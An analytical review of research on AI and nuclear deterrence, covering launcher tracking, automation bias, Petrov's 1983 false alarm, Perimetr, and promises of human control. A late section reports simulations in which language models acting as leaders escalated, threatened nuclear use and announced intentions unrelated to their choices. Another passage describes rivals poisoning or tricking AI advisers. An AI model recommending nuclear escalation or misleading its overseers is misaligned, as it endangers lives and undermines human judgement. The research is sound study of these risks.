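There is much better evidence that missile defence and American precision weapons drove these projects than that AI did. Geist and Lohn attribute Poseidon to Russian fears about American counterforce and missile defence. Russia began building the Khabarovsk in 2014, and the idea of a giant nuclear torpedo goes back to the 1950s. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that American progress in AI could have added to Russia's insecurity, but only as one possible reason among several. When Putin unveiled Sarmat in 2018, he boasted that it could evade missile defences. Russia also needed to replace its old liquid-fuelled missiles, which it had kept in service more than 20 years longer than planned.

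Russia seems to have returned to heavy missiles in silos because it feared for its mobile missiles. That fear is the closest link to the argument about tracking, but it began before machine learning had improved much. With Poseidon, AI is easier to identify as part of the response than as part of the threat, because the drone would have to find its own way past the defences. Both weapons support the claim that a government that doubts it could retaliate will build strange and sometimes dangerous forces, whatever caused the doubt.

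### Conventional attacks and the pace of war

A state can also fear for its nuclear weapons during a conventional war, even if nobody is trying to destroy them. Boulanin and colleagues draw on *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), in which James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued that vulnerable command-and-control systems raise the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war. "Entanglement" means that nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, locations or communications, or that conventional weapons can threaten nuclear ones.

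Suppose a country uses the same satellites to detect nuclear missiles and to direct its air defences. An enemy disables the satellites to protect its bombers. The people in the country's command centre could mistake this for the first move of a nuclear attack, and they would have lost one of their main instruments for checking. The result could be inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act has an unintended effect on the adversary.

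AI could add to this danger by improving conventional weapons. Boulanin and colleagues mention missiles better able to get through defences, stealthy uncrewed aircraft, and cyberattacks on the networks that control nuclear forces. They found Chinese and Russian experts especially worried that a fast, precise conventional attack might damage their command systems. Better defences could also add to the danger, because a state that no longer expects its conventional attack to succeed might turn to low-yield nuclear weapons. Boulanin and colleagues see such doubts about conventional attack as one factor in the American decision to put low-yield warheads on submarines.

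Horowitz is more concerned with time, as he was in *When Speed Kills* (2019). Armed forces want AI partly because it would let them act faster than an opponent can decide. A government might then fear that it would lose a conventional war too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons, or that its leaders would be killed before they could make one. To guard against this, it might plan to launch on warning of an attack or authorise commanders in advance to fire (pre-delegation). Hypersonic missiles also shorten the time available, but Horowitz thinks AI in particular creates a temptation to leave the judgement to software. He cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on fast and slow thinking to argue that hurried leaders rely more on snap judgements.

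Horowitz also gives a good reason to doubt that speed is so dangerous. Nuclear states already plan for losing a conventional war, since that is one of the main situations in which they might use nuclear weapons. A government with nuclear-armed submarines safe at sea could lose its army in a week and still have time to decide whether to use them. Speed is more dangerous for a government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons or its command system along with the conventional war, and he accepts that shared command systems make this more likely.

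### Reasons to expect restraint

Both the state that has the tracker and the state that fears it may be more cautious than this argument assumes. Horowitz points out that leaders want to keep control over escalation, and that an attacker would probably hesitate to strike hidden weapons because so much could go wrong. The threshold formula does not account for this caution. A leader who estimates F at 30 but is very unsure of it may act as if it were 90.

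Caution does less to prevent the slower reactions, such as building more missiles or sending submarines to sea early. These steps alarm a rival, but they will often seem prudent to the government that takes them.

AI can also help a weaker state protect its forces. Horowitz suggests that a country with few nuclear weapons might put some of them on uncrewed submarines or aircraft that can stay out for months, so that fewer would be at their bases when an attack came. Boulanin and colleagues add that AI could protect command networks against cyberattack and predict when equipment will fail. In the threshold calculation, any of these would raise an attacker's expected loss from retaliation. Uncrewed nuclear weapons carry an obvious risk, because no crew is aboard to notice that something is wrong and a machine at sea for months may be unable to contact its commanders. Software that protects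 networks and predicts breakdowns seems a safer way to get some of the same benefit.

Better intelligence can also be stabilizing. A government that can see its rival's missiles in their garages has less reason to fear an attack, so the same satellite that reduces F may also reduce p. Geist and Lohn imagine that if surprise attacks became harder to prepare, threats of attack would be less plausible. Allies with good information would need less reassurance, the United States could manage with a smaller arsenal, and its adversaries would feel safer as a result.

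Geist and Lohn attach three conditions to this favorable outcome: all the states need equally good intelligence, their intentions must really be benign, and their confidence in the intelligence must be justified. The first condition is hard to meet in the cases that matter most, because one side wants a lead in tracking and the other fears it. If only the stronger state can track its rival, the weaker one is exposed and gets no reassurance. Geist and Lohn also warn that an aggressor confident of predicting escalation might take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

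### Confidence and the adoption of AI

If doubt about retaliation makes states take risks, it should also affect the risks they take with AI itself. The main thesis of Horowitz's 2026 article is that the more confidence a nuclear state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways that allow escalation at machine speed. In 2019, he, Scharre and Velez-Green had reasoned the same way about automation in general.

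Horowitz relies mainly on a comparison between the United States and Russia. Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, and Russian sources have speculated about an uncrewed nuclear bomber. Horowitz expects that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may also find automation more tempting than states with secure forces.

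The pattern fits the thesis, but it also fits other explanations. Russia's conventional forces are weaker than America's, so it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, however safe those weapons are from attack. Horowitz himself adds that autocratic governments often distrust their own soldiers and may want fewer people involved in carrying out a launch order. On this explanation, Russia and North Korea, both autocracies, would be drawn to automation even if all their missiles were certain to survive.

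A more informative case would be a state for which these explanations predict different behavior. Britain is a democracy with a close ally in the United States, but it may have only one missile submarine at sea, so judging by second-strike capability alone, it should be among the more tempted. China is an autocracy whose experts worry that its submarines might not survive, yet Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Horowitz expects less secure states to be less willing to make such commitments. China may have more confidence in its forces than its experts' worries suggest, or the commitment may have required it to give up very little.

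## AI in early warning and advice to leaders

A government can keep AI away from its launch controls and still let it influence the decision to launch. Armed forces already use software to help detect missiles, and in future a president might also use it to judge what a rival's troop movements mean or which response looks safest. Geist and Lohn made this advisory role their second main case, after missile tracking, and called it AI as a "trusted adviser". The danger has a wider mix of causes than in the tracking case. The software may be wrong or an enemy may have tampered with it, and a government that fears losing its missiles in an attack has reasons to rely on it anyway.

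### The trusted adviser

Geist and Lohn thought the United States was unlikely to connect AI directly to its launchers. They expected software to gain influence because people would see it succeed at other tasks. DeepMind, whose AlphaGo had won at Go, was working on StarCraft, a computer game in which players manage supplies as well as armies. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 a program might play parts of military wargames better than any human. Commanders who had watched it do so would probably value its suggestions at least as highly as a human adviser's. Everyday use would add to this trust, since people already let software choose their driving routes and answer simple emails.

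Some participants at RAND's workshops were convinced that nobody would let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine becoming comfortable with it. The difference seemed generational, which suggests that officials in 2040 will be more willing to allow this than those in 2017.

Skill at games is weak evidence of skill in a nuclear crisis. A Go program can play millions of games and learn from the results, but there has never been a nuclear exchange to learn from. Wargames and simulations can supply substitute data, but this data reflects their designers' assumptions about how leaders behave. Geist and Lohn fairly point out that human advisers have no experience of a nuclear exchange either, though skill at Go would not be a reason to trust their advice.

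An AI program that advises leaders in a nuclear crisis also faces a rival that may gain a great deal from a wrong answer, whereas nobody involved gains when a driver is given the wrong route. The rival could use the same tricks as against tracking software, such as corrupting the data the program learns from. It could also change the advice before it reaches the leader's screen, or move its forces and issue public statements in a sequence designed to lead the program to the wrong conclusion.

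Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker who thinks it has found a pattern of launches that the program will classify as safe even as the missiles approach. The attacker may be wrong, but would find out only after firing. They worry mostly about a rival overestimating tracking software, but think that overestimating advisory software would do more harm if its own users did it than if a rival did. Testing would help, but the testers would have to think of every trick an enemy might try.

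### The false alarm of 1983

Horowitz and colleagues describe a false alarm in 1983 at Oko, the Soviet satellite system that looked for American missile launches. The system registered five launches with the highest level of confidence. A siren sounded, and a large red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on watch, was responsible for alerting the Soviet leadership to an attack. He correctly reported a malfunction instead. He later said that he had a funny feeling in his gut and had put the odds of a real attack at about even.

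Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and nobody knows what they would have chosen. The incident shows how much the wording of a warning matters. Horowitz and colleagues note that the satellites had measured a flash, and that "missile strike" was an interpretation of it. A screen that showed only a flash would have left the interpretation to the officer, though this would have taken some time.

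An officer's confidence in an alarm should also depend on the political situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000. If the chance of a surprise attack on a quiet night is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of attack might be one in a thousand, the same alarm would be about 91 per cent likely to be real. Satellites cannot measure how likely an attack was before the alarm, so somebody has to estimate it by judging the rival's intentions, and a badly frightened government will judge them to be worse.

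### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and colleagues relied partly on flight-simulator experiments that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Participants with a very good but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than participants with no aid. Those with the aid missed problems it had not flagged and followed its advice even when their training and other reliable instruments contradicted it.

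Horowitz and colleagues also cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their radar system. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Having a human make the final decision therefore does not prevent such errors if that person no longer checks the system's information.

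People can also trust machines too little. In other experiments that Horowitz and colleagues cite, people preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better, and they lost confidence faster in an algorithm that made mistakes than in a human who did. These results are compatible with the evidence that people trust machines too much if people are slow to accept a machine but stop checking it once it has proved reliable. This would be a problem for early warning, because a good system might give its operators years of correct reports before its first serious error.

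Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, consider both kinds of mistake and suggest calculating the risk with an event tree, a method from nuclear power regulation that multiplies the chances of each safeguard failing. Suppose an AI system reports one false threat a year, automatic cross-checks miss one in 100 of these, and human operators miss one in 100 of those that get through. A false threat would then get past both safeguards about once in 10,000 years. But if the operators assume that any threat that passes the cross-checks is real, and so miss half of the false ones, this would happen about once in 200 years. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method is weak at estimating human and organisational failures, which matter most in this example.

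Officers on nuclear duty may not behave like the people in a flight simulator. Petrov did not, and Horowitz thinks militaries have strong reasons to train their operators against automation bias. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it, so training may well help, though it would be harder to train a head of government.

Bias can also get into the data, as it did in a Soviet program called VRYAN. The KGB developed it to compare Soviet and American power and to warn leaders when a pre-emptive nuclear strike would be necessary. Soviet leaders believed that the United States wanted a first-strike capability, and intelligence officers tended to send in reports that agreed with them. The program's assessments then strengthened that belief. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders, many of them trained as engineers,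 may have found its numbers more convincing than other evidence. Later in 1983, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces during a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, for fear that it was cover for a real attack. VRYAN made this fear worse without a software fault or hacking.

### Why an insecure government believes the alarm sooner

Every warning system has to balance false alarms against missed attacks. Horowitz and colleagues cite research by Lora Saalman, who found that American officials worry first about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more that their system will miss an attack. The difference makes sense if China is less sure than the United States that its forces would survive an attack.

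The balance can be written as a simple inequality (an illustration, not taken from these studies). Let p be the probability that an alarm is real. Let W be the loss from launching in response to a false alarm, and M the extra loss from waiting if the attack turns out to be real. Launching looks better when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W/(W + M).

In both of these examples, W is 100. A government with submarines safe at sea loses little by waiting, because it can retaliate later, so M may be only 1. It would have to be 99 per cent sure of an attack before launching. For a government that expects to lose all its missiles, M might be 100, and the threshold falls to 50 per cent, the same as Petrov's estimate in 1983 of the chance that the attack was real.

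Governments that plan to launch under attack evidently give M a high value, or at least want their rivals to think they do. One can object that M should never be so high, since retaliation would not bring anyone back to life, and a leader who considered this might put M close to zero.

An insecure government has the least time to check a warning, which gives it more reason to automate its warning system or delegate the authority to launch. Saltini and Pan expect states that feel at a disadvantage to accept more risk from AI in return for speed. Better software could prevent some false alarms, but it could not change the government's low threshold for acting on a warning, which comes from its fear of losing its missiles.

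### Perimetr

The Soviet Perimetr system was an attempt to deal with the fear that a first strike would prevent retaliation. According to interviews with former Soviet officers, which Horowitz and colleagues summarise, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors for light, radiation, pressure and ground movement would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command. If no order to stop came within a set period, perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. Those officers could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

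Historians still lack agreed answers to several basic questions:

- **Whether it entered service.** Some former officials said that the Soviet Union investigated such a system, and possibly developed it, but never deployed it. They may have been talking only about a fully automatic version. Other sources say that Perimetr was active.
- **How automatic it was.** Even the sources who confirm that it was active are vague about how much the machine did.
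- **Who received the authority to launch.** Geist and Lohn mention field commanders, while other accounts mention the officers in the bunker.
- **What remains of it.** Geist and Lohn report Russian media claims that Perimetr still exists and uses some form of AI.

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimetr, which is strange if its purpose was deterrence. Former officers explained that it was meant to influence Soviet leaders instead. If a warning was ambiguous, the leaders could wait, because they knew that someone would retaliate even if they were dead. In the inequality above, Perimetr reduces M and so raises the threshold for launching.

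That benefit is a reason to doubt that automation always makes a crisis more dangerous. But once the system was on, a single nuclear explosion from some other cause, together with a communications failure, could have left the decision to a few officers who could not consult anyone.

### An American "dead hand"

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own version of the Soviet dead hand, because they feared that newer missiles would leave a president too little time to respond to an attack. An article in War on the Rocks, an American national security website, sets out the main objections to automating a launch. Automated systems can fail badly, as Boeing's 737 MAX did in the crashes of 2018 and 2019, and hackers might try to start a war between their enemies. A system based on machine learning would also be harder to understand than the Soviet one,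 which followed rules its engineers had written.

Besides gaining speed, a state might use automation to make its nuclear threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal, but a computer would carry it out anyway unless somebody programmed it not to. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested the idea with survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, with different versions of a Russian warning to NATO countries not to help.

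Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. All three experiments also gave some evidence that automating a threat made it even more credible or effective, though Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence somewhat inconsistent. Automated threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with vague threats, they made members of the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. The public, unlike the members of parliament, also thought automated threats were more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results do not mean states should build such systems.

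Respondents in the experiment read that the threat was automated, but a real government would have to prove it. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Because automation is mostly software, a state might automate its threat without being able to show that it had done so, and would then give up control and gain nothing.

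AI Frontiers' guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let a machine make nuclear decisions, because leaders are too confident in their own judgement and authoritarian ones are even less willing to share power. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. The argument is fairly persuasive about automatic launch, and public pledges of human control support it, but it is less persuasive about advice. The commentary says that leaders would not "blindly follow" a machine, but the Patriot crews had not formally given up their judgement either. A president might also never know that software had selected or summarised the reports they received.

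### What better warning could do

Geist and Lohn thought AI could also make early warning more reliable, and fewer false alarms would make an accidental war less likely. Horowitz adds that software which recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. This gain is limited because software cannot lengthen a missile's flight. AI Frontiers puts the traditional time for verifying an attack and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, so even one or two extra minutes could be valuable.

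Horowitz and colleagues also suggest that programs could search large amounts of intelligence for unusual military activity, even without a known pattern to look for. They add that uncrewed aircraft could relay orders if an enemy disabled the communications satellites, and that networks could repair themselves after an attack. These ideas were speculative in 2019. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* recommends combining the speed and precision of machines with the flexibility of human judgement. This is sensible, but the experience of the Patriot crews shows that it is hard to do.

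In an older example, automation made a concession easier. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Horowitz and colleagues think both governments were comfortable with this partly because computers could reportedly restore the wartime targets in ten seconds. But Russian missiles were reportedly programmed to return to those targets if launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still have hit the United States.

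Better warning would make officers less likely to question the false alarms that remained. In the earlier example, suppose AI cuts false alarms from one night in 10,000 to one in 100,000. An alarm in a severe crisis is then about 99 per cent likely to be real, compared with 91 per cent before. Officers would be right to trust it more, and the improvement should still reduce the danger overall unless people become more than ten times as likely to act on each false alarm. Horowitz thinks slightly too much distrust could be a useful safeguard. Far too much would waste the improvement, because officers might ignore a system that correctly showed no attack.

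### Language models in simulated crises

Geist and Lohn had no suitable program to test when they wrote about the trusted adviser, but researchers can now ask large language models what they would do in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Each player also announced an intention, which did not have to match its choice. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

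Payne found that the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some did reduce the level of violence at times. Deadlines had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one.

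AI Frontiers reports that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". Payne describes strategic nuclear attack as rare, so most of the 95 per cent must refer to something less than all-out war. Every game ended with a winner, whereas real crises often end in a compromise that both leaders can call a success.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models with single questions instead of a game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation and the rest arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to prevent it. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences about the danger. They put each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, with the answer choices in random order, and collected about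 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Most of these responses recommended threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its responses, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate, but their study design cannot establish whether they are.

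The most useful result for the trusted-adviser case may be that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An official who asked once might take the answer for a considered judgement, even though asking again could have produced a different one. The researchers ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness, so a less random setting might make the answers more consistent. They also warn that their multiple-choice questions don't reflect how people use these models.

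This inconsistency also complicates one of Geist and Lohn's more optimistic ideas, that a state might share its advisory program with its rival so that each side could see what would provoke the other. A copy that changes its answer from one run to the next would provide little reassurance. Even a consistent program could let a rival take provocative actions up to the point where the advice changed.

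Both studies measure how models behave when researchers ask them to act as leaders or advise leaders. RAND's main question in 2018 was how AI changes the choices governments face, and that question would remain open even if a model passed every behavioural test. A rival that believed it could fool even an excellent AI adviser might still be tempted to attack. The studies can help officials reject an unreliable model or find wording that makes a model more aggressive. To learn how much a model's advice matters, researchers would have to give experienced officers the same simulated crisis with and without the advice and compare their decisions.

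## Arms-control remedies and what states have agreed

A government can test its own AI adviser, but that doesn't protect its missiles if a rival may soon be able to track them. If the danger is structural, the remedy has to change what rivals can do to each other, or what each believes the other can do. The threshold calculation used earlier to describe a leader's choice helps to compare proposals. A measure can make retaliation more certain, which makes striking first more dangerous, or make an enemy attack look less likely, which makes it easier to wait. RAND and SIPRI proposed measures of both kinds. States have since mainly promised that humans will make the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is neither kind of measure.

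### Keeping strike weapons at a distance

Geist and Lohn's most concrete proposal is a verifiable agreement not to base or deploy weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of mobile launchers. An attacker has to fire from close by however good its tracking software is, so the agreement could prevent the short flight times that make the software dangerous without restricting the software itself. More launchers would survive an attack, and the weaker state would not see a build-up of such weapons around its borders in a crisis.

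Geist and Lohn do not set a distance, and choosing one would be hard. To guarantee a flight time of ten minutes, a subsonic cruise missile, which covers about 15 km a minute, would have to stay 150 km away. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 100 km a minute and would have to stay 1,000 km away. Negotiators would therefore need a separate distance for each class of weapon and would have to revise the distances as missiles became faster. The agreement would also be less effective against a missile that receives the launcher's new position in flight.

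The agreement is easiest to reach where distance already provides much of the protection, as it does for launchers deep inside Russia or China. But a zone of 1,000 km around North Korea's launchers would cover most or all of South Korea, whose government would be unlikely to agree to remove its own missiles.

Inspectors and satellites could check missile batteries at fixed bases fairly well. Ships, submarines and bombers are more difficult because they can cross a boundary within hours, and would be most likely to do so in a crisis. The agreement might still be useful, since crossing an agreed line is a clearer warning than a deployment that could be an ordinary exercise, though a frightened government might react to the warning by launching. Negotiators would also have to draw the line around national borders or large patrol areas. If they measured from the launchers themselves, inspectors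 would need to know the locations that the agreement was meant to keep secret.

### Controlling sensors instead of software

RAND's workshop participants had also suggested controlling sensor platforms. Two rivals might agree, for example, to keep surveillance drones away from each other's launcher patrol areas, or not to lay sonar arrays near each other's submarine bases. Such limits would leave gaps in tracking that better software could not easily fill.

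This idea works least well for satellites, because those that track launchers can also count missiles for an arms-control treaty and show that a rival is not preparing to attack. Banning them would make treaties harder to verify and surprise attack harder to rule out. States could instead limit how continuously they watch a particular area, but a rival would struggle to check where a satellite was pointing, and a government might buy the missing images from a private company.

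Geist and Lohn wanted diplomats, military officials and technology experts to start coordinating while AI was still maturing. That is good advice, because a state finds it easier to give up a capability it does not yet have. But at that stage officials are also least sure what they are giving up, and states that expect to gain a lead have the most reason to refuse.

### SIPRI's four measures

Boulanin and colleagues were more cautious about what states would accept. They thought the political conditions for arms control had worsened dramatically, while discussion of the risks from AI was still new and speculative. They recommended four measures, which states could take one after another or all at once.

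Raising awareness of the risks among officials, companies and civil society is the easiest remedy, and it needs no verification. It would help a government that overestimates its rival's technology or its own, but it would not calm one with good reason to be afraid. A realistic briefing on a tracking system that works might alarm such a government further.

Boulanin and colleagues also recommend transparency and confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and dialogues, which reduce misunderstanding between rivals. These measures can make an attack look less likely, but they do not make a launcher harder to destroy. If a state announces an exercise in advance, for example, its rival is less likely to mistake the exercise for preparation for war. The rival can check whether the exercise takes place as announced, but not whether the state has announced everything.

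The third measure is to work on the problems together and look for ways AI could help arms control. For instance, software that sorts satellite images could help inspectors notice a new missile base. Both sides would have to trust the software. Here too, the skill involved is close to that of tracking, so a state might reasonably hesitate to help a rival improve it.

Only the fourth measure, agreed limits on AI in nuclear forces, would restrict what states may build. It could prevent an automatic launch system or an uncrewed nuclear bomber. It might not cover a conventional drone or an intelligence program that searches for another state's nuclear weapons, because these are not part of a nuclear force. Boulanin and colleagues list lost confidence in second-strike capabilities among the nuclear risks of AI, so a limit confined to nuclear forces would leave part of the problem they identify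 unaddressed.

They also compare the forms an agreement could take. A treaty carries the most authority, but it can take decades to negotiate and may include only the few terms that every party accepts. A government can act alone much faster, but it can reverse its decision just as quickly. They consider confidence-building measures a useful compromise.

Of the possible forums they listed, they thought only the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, looked suitable. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating body, works by consensus and had produced no substantial result for two decades. The review meetings of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already had too many subjects to cover. The First Committee can set up groups of experts and draft resolutions, which do not bind states but can establish norms. The Assembly has since adopted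 a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so they seem to have chosen the right forum, although the resolution does not restrict tracking.

Some of the technical advice in this research requires no agreement between states. One recommendation is to keep early-warning systems separate from launch-command systems, with humans as the only link between them. Others are thorough testing, screens that help operators understand the situation, and training against automation bias. A government benefits from these steps whether or not its rival takes them, which makes them much easier to adopt than a limit on sensors. They reduce the chance that a government acts on a false alarm, but they would not remove the fear that makes it hurry.

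### Can nuclear arms control serve as a model?

The doubts raised at RAND's last workshop about arms control for AI make sense if the aim is to control algorithms. Anyone who has a program can copy it, whereas making bomb fuel requires large plants and unusual materials. The doubts apply less to distance limits and sensors, which involve objects that inspectors can count.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas was more hopeful in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2019 article that Horowitz cites. Maas drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. The first is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them, and the second is that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. The third is that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures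 that complex, tightly connected systems eventually produce. Maas therefore concluded that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

A norm can slow a technology without stopping it, so Maas's argument does not depend on copying the rules against nuclear proliferation exactly, which RAND's San Francisco participants had thought impossible. He was much less hopeful about human control, the remedy that states later adopted.

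### Promises of human control

The main commitments so far are political statements, none of them a treaty:

| Date | Document | States | On nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Working paper for the NPT Review Conference | France, Britain, United States | Human control over decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | United States | A human "in the loop" for critical actions |
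| 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy | About 60 states | No sentence on human control in the updated version |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action of the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States among others | Human control and involvement in nuclear decisions |
| November 2024 | Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | United States, China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |

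The table lists China, France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States, five of the nine nuclear-armed states, as supporters of human control. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have not taken a clear official position. The commander of Russia's missile forces has called replacing a human in the decision "currently impractical", because AI is not yet well enough understood. He could change this judgement about today's technology without breaking any promise.

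The American wording of 2022 is the broadest. The Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. If officials took "informing" literally, the promise would cover early warning and much of the intelligence that reaches a president. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, so a leader could comply with it while relying entirely on information produced by a machine about what was happening.

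Governments mean different things by human control. A human "in the loop" normally has to approve an action, while a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene. SIPRI reports that states have yet to specify which actions must stay under human control. It also quotes experts who think commitments to human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without supporting benchmarks and rules.

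The updated version of the 2023 Political Declaration omits the principle of human control over nuclear weapons because of objections raised when the United States was looking for supporters. Officials from states without nuclear weapons worried that the principle might make a human decision to use them seem legitimate. Horowitz, who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, still values the declaration as the start of shared norms for responsible behaviour. It may be, but its sponsors gave up the commitment most relevant to nuclear weapons in order to gain signatures.

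Congress has considered making the American promise firmer. In 2023, members introduced a bill to prohibit spending government money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. The annual defence authorisation act for 2025 then stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A law is harder for a later administration to abandon than a posture review, but it cannot bind Russia or China, and foreign governments still have no way to inspect the software.

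### What happens to the promise under pressure

A state that doubts its ability to retaliate might hand the launch decision to a machine, and a promise of human control rules out that dangerous response. The promise may also reduce the pressure to copy a rival, since a government has less reason to automate if it believes nobody else is doing so. These benefits may matter more than anything else in this section if there is another false alarm like the one in 1983.

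But the insecure states that Horowitz expects to be reluctant to sign the promise are also the ones most tempted by an automatic trigger. A strict promise could even make such a state more anxious, because if only a few leaders can order retaliation, an enemy gains by killing them first. This fear led the Soviet Union to develop Perimetr. Secure communications and leaders who can survive an attack would make the promise easier to keep.

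Short warning times also limit human control. Pakistan endorsed the REAIM Blueprint in September 2024. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which use AI for guidance and target recognition, at Pakistani targets, including Nur Khan air base, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to SIPRI, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30–45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had some reason to exaggerate, but a person with half a minute to approve a warning system's report has little real control. SIPRI thinks the episode gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI.

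Outsiders could verify very little of this, since a state could keep a human in the loop in peacetime and remove them in a crisis by changing a setting. Governments can at least explain their procedures. India has said publicly that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use. This proves nothing about the machines used to advise the council, but it gives other governments something specific to ask about.

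Horowitz adds in a footnote that if larger arsenals or better launch vehicles make a state more confident of retaliating, it may have less need for dangerous uses of AI. A treaty that cut the number of missiles could then increase the temptation to automate the rest. Negotiators could avoid this by making the remaining missiles harder to destroy, but that depends on how well an adversary can track them.

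### The missing limit on tracking

None of the commitments in the table restricts a state's ability to find another state's launchers or submarines. A country could keep a human in charge of every nuclear decision and still use AI to track its rival's entire retaliatory force. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested AI on sonar data as a way to track Chinese submarines. The test was consistent with the promise Britain and the United States had made the year before to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

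The United States applies a looser standard to conventional weapons. Its defence department requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A conventional missile aimed at a nuclear launcher falls under this rule, even though the other side might see the strike as the start of a nuclear war.

In a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer focus on these conventional systems. They expect the large and varied arsenals of technologically advanced states to remain fairly secure in the near term, but think smaller forces may become more vulnerable. They also cite Ukraine's use of AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so an agreement among nuclear-armed states would not have covered these attacks. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists drones among the aerospace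 attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.

The fear has spread to the United States, which has the least cause for it. According to SIPRI, a May 2024 report from America's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could threaten American missile submarines, and argued for road-mobile missiles to supplement them. Most of the technical evidence suggests that the submarines are safe for decades. If an American laboratory is worried enough to recommend new missiles, Chinese and Pakistani planners are unlikely to be less worried.

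States have avoided a limit on tracking because the same sensors are useful in conventional war, the leading power would lose an advantage, and a weaker power may have little to offer in return. Horowitz observes that the United States generally opposes limits on capabilities but has made something of an exception for AI in nuclear decisions. The United States gives up little by making this exception, since American officials were not eager to automate those decisions anyway.

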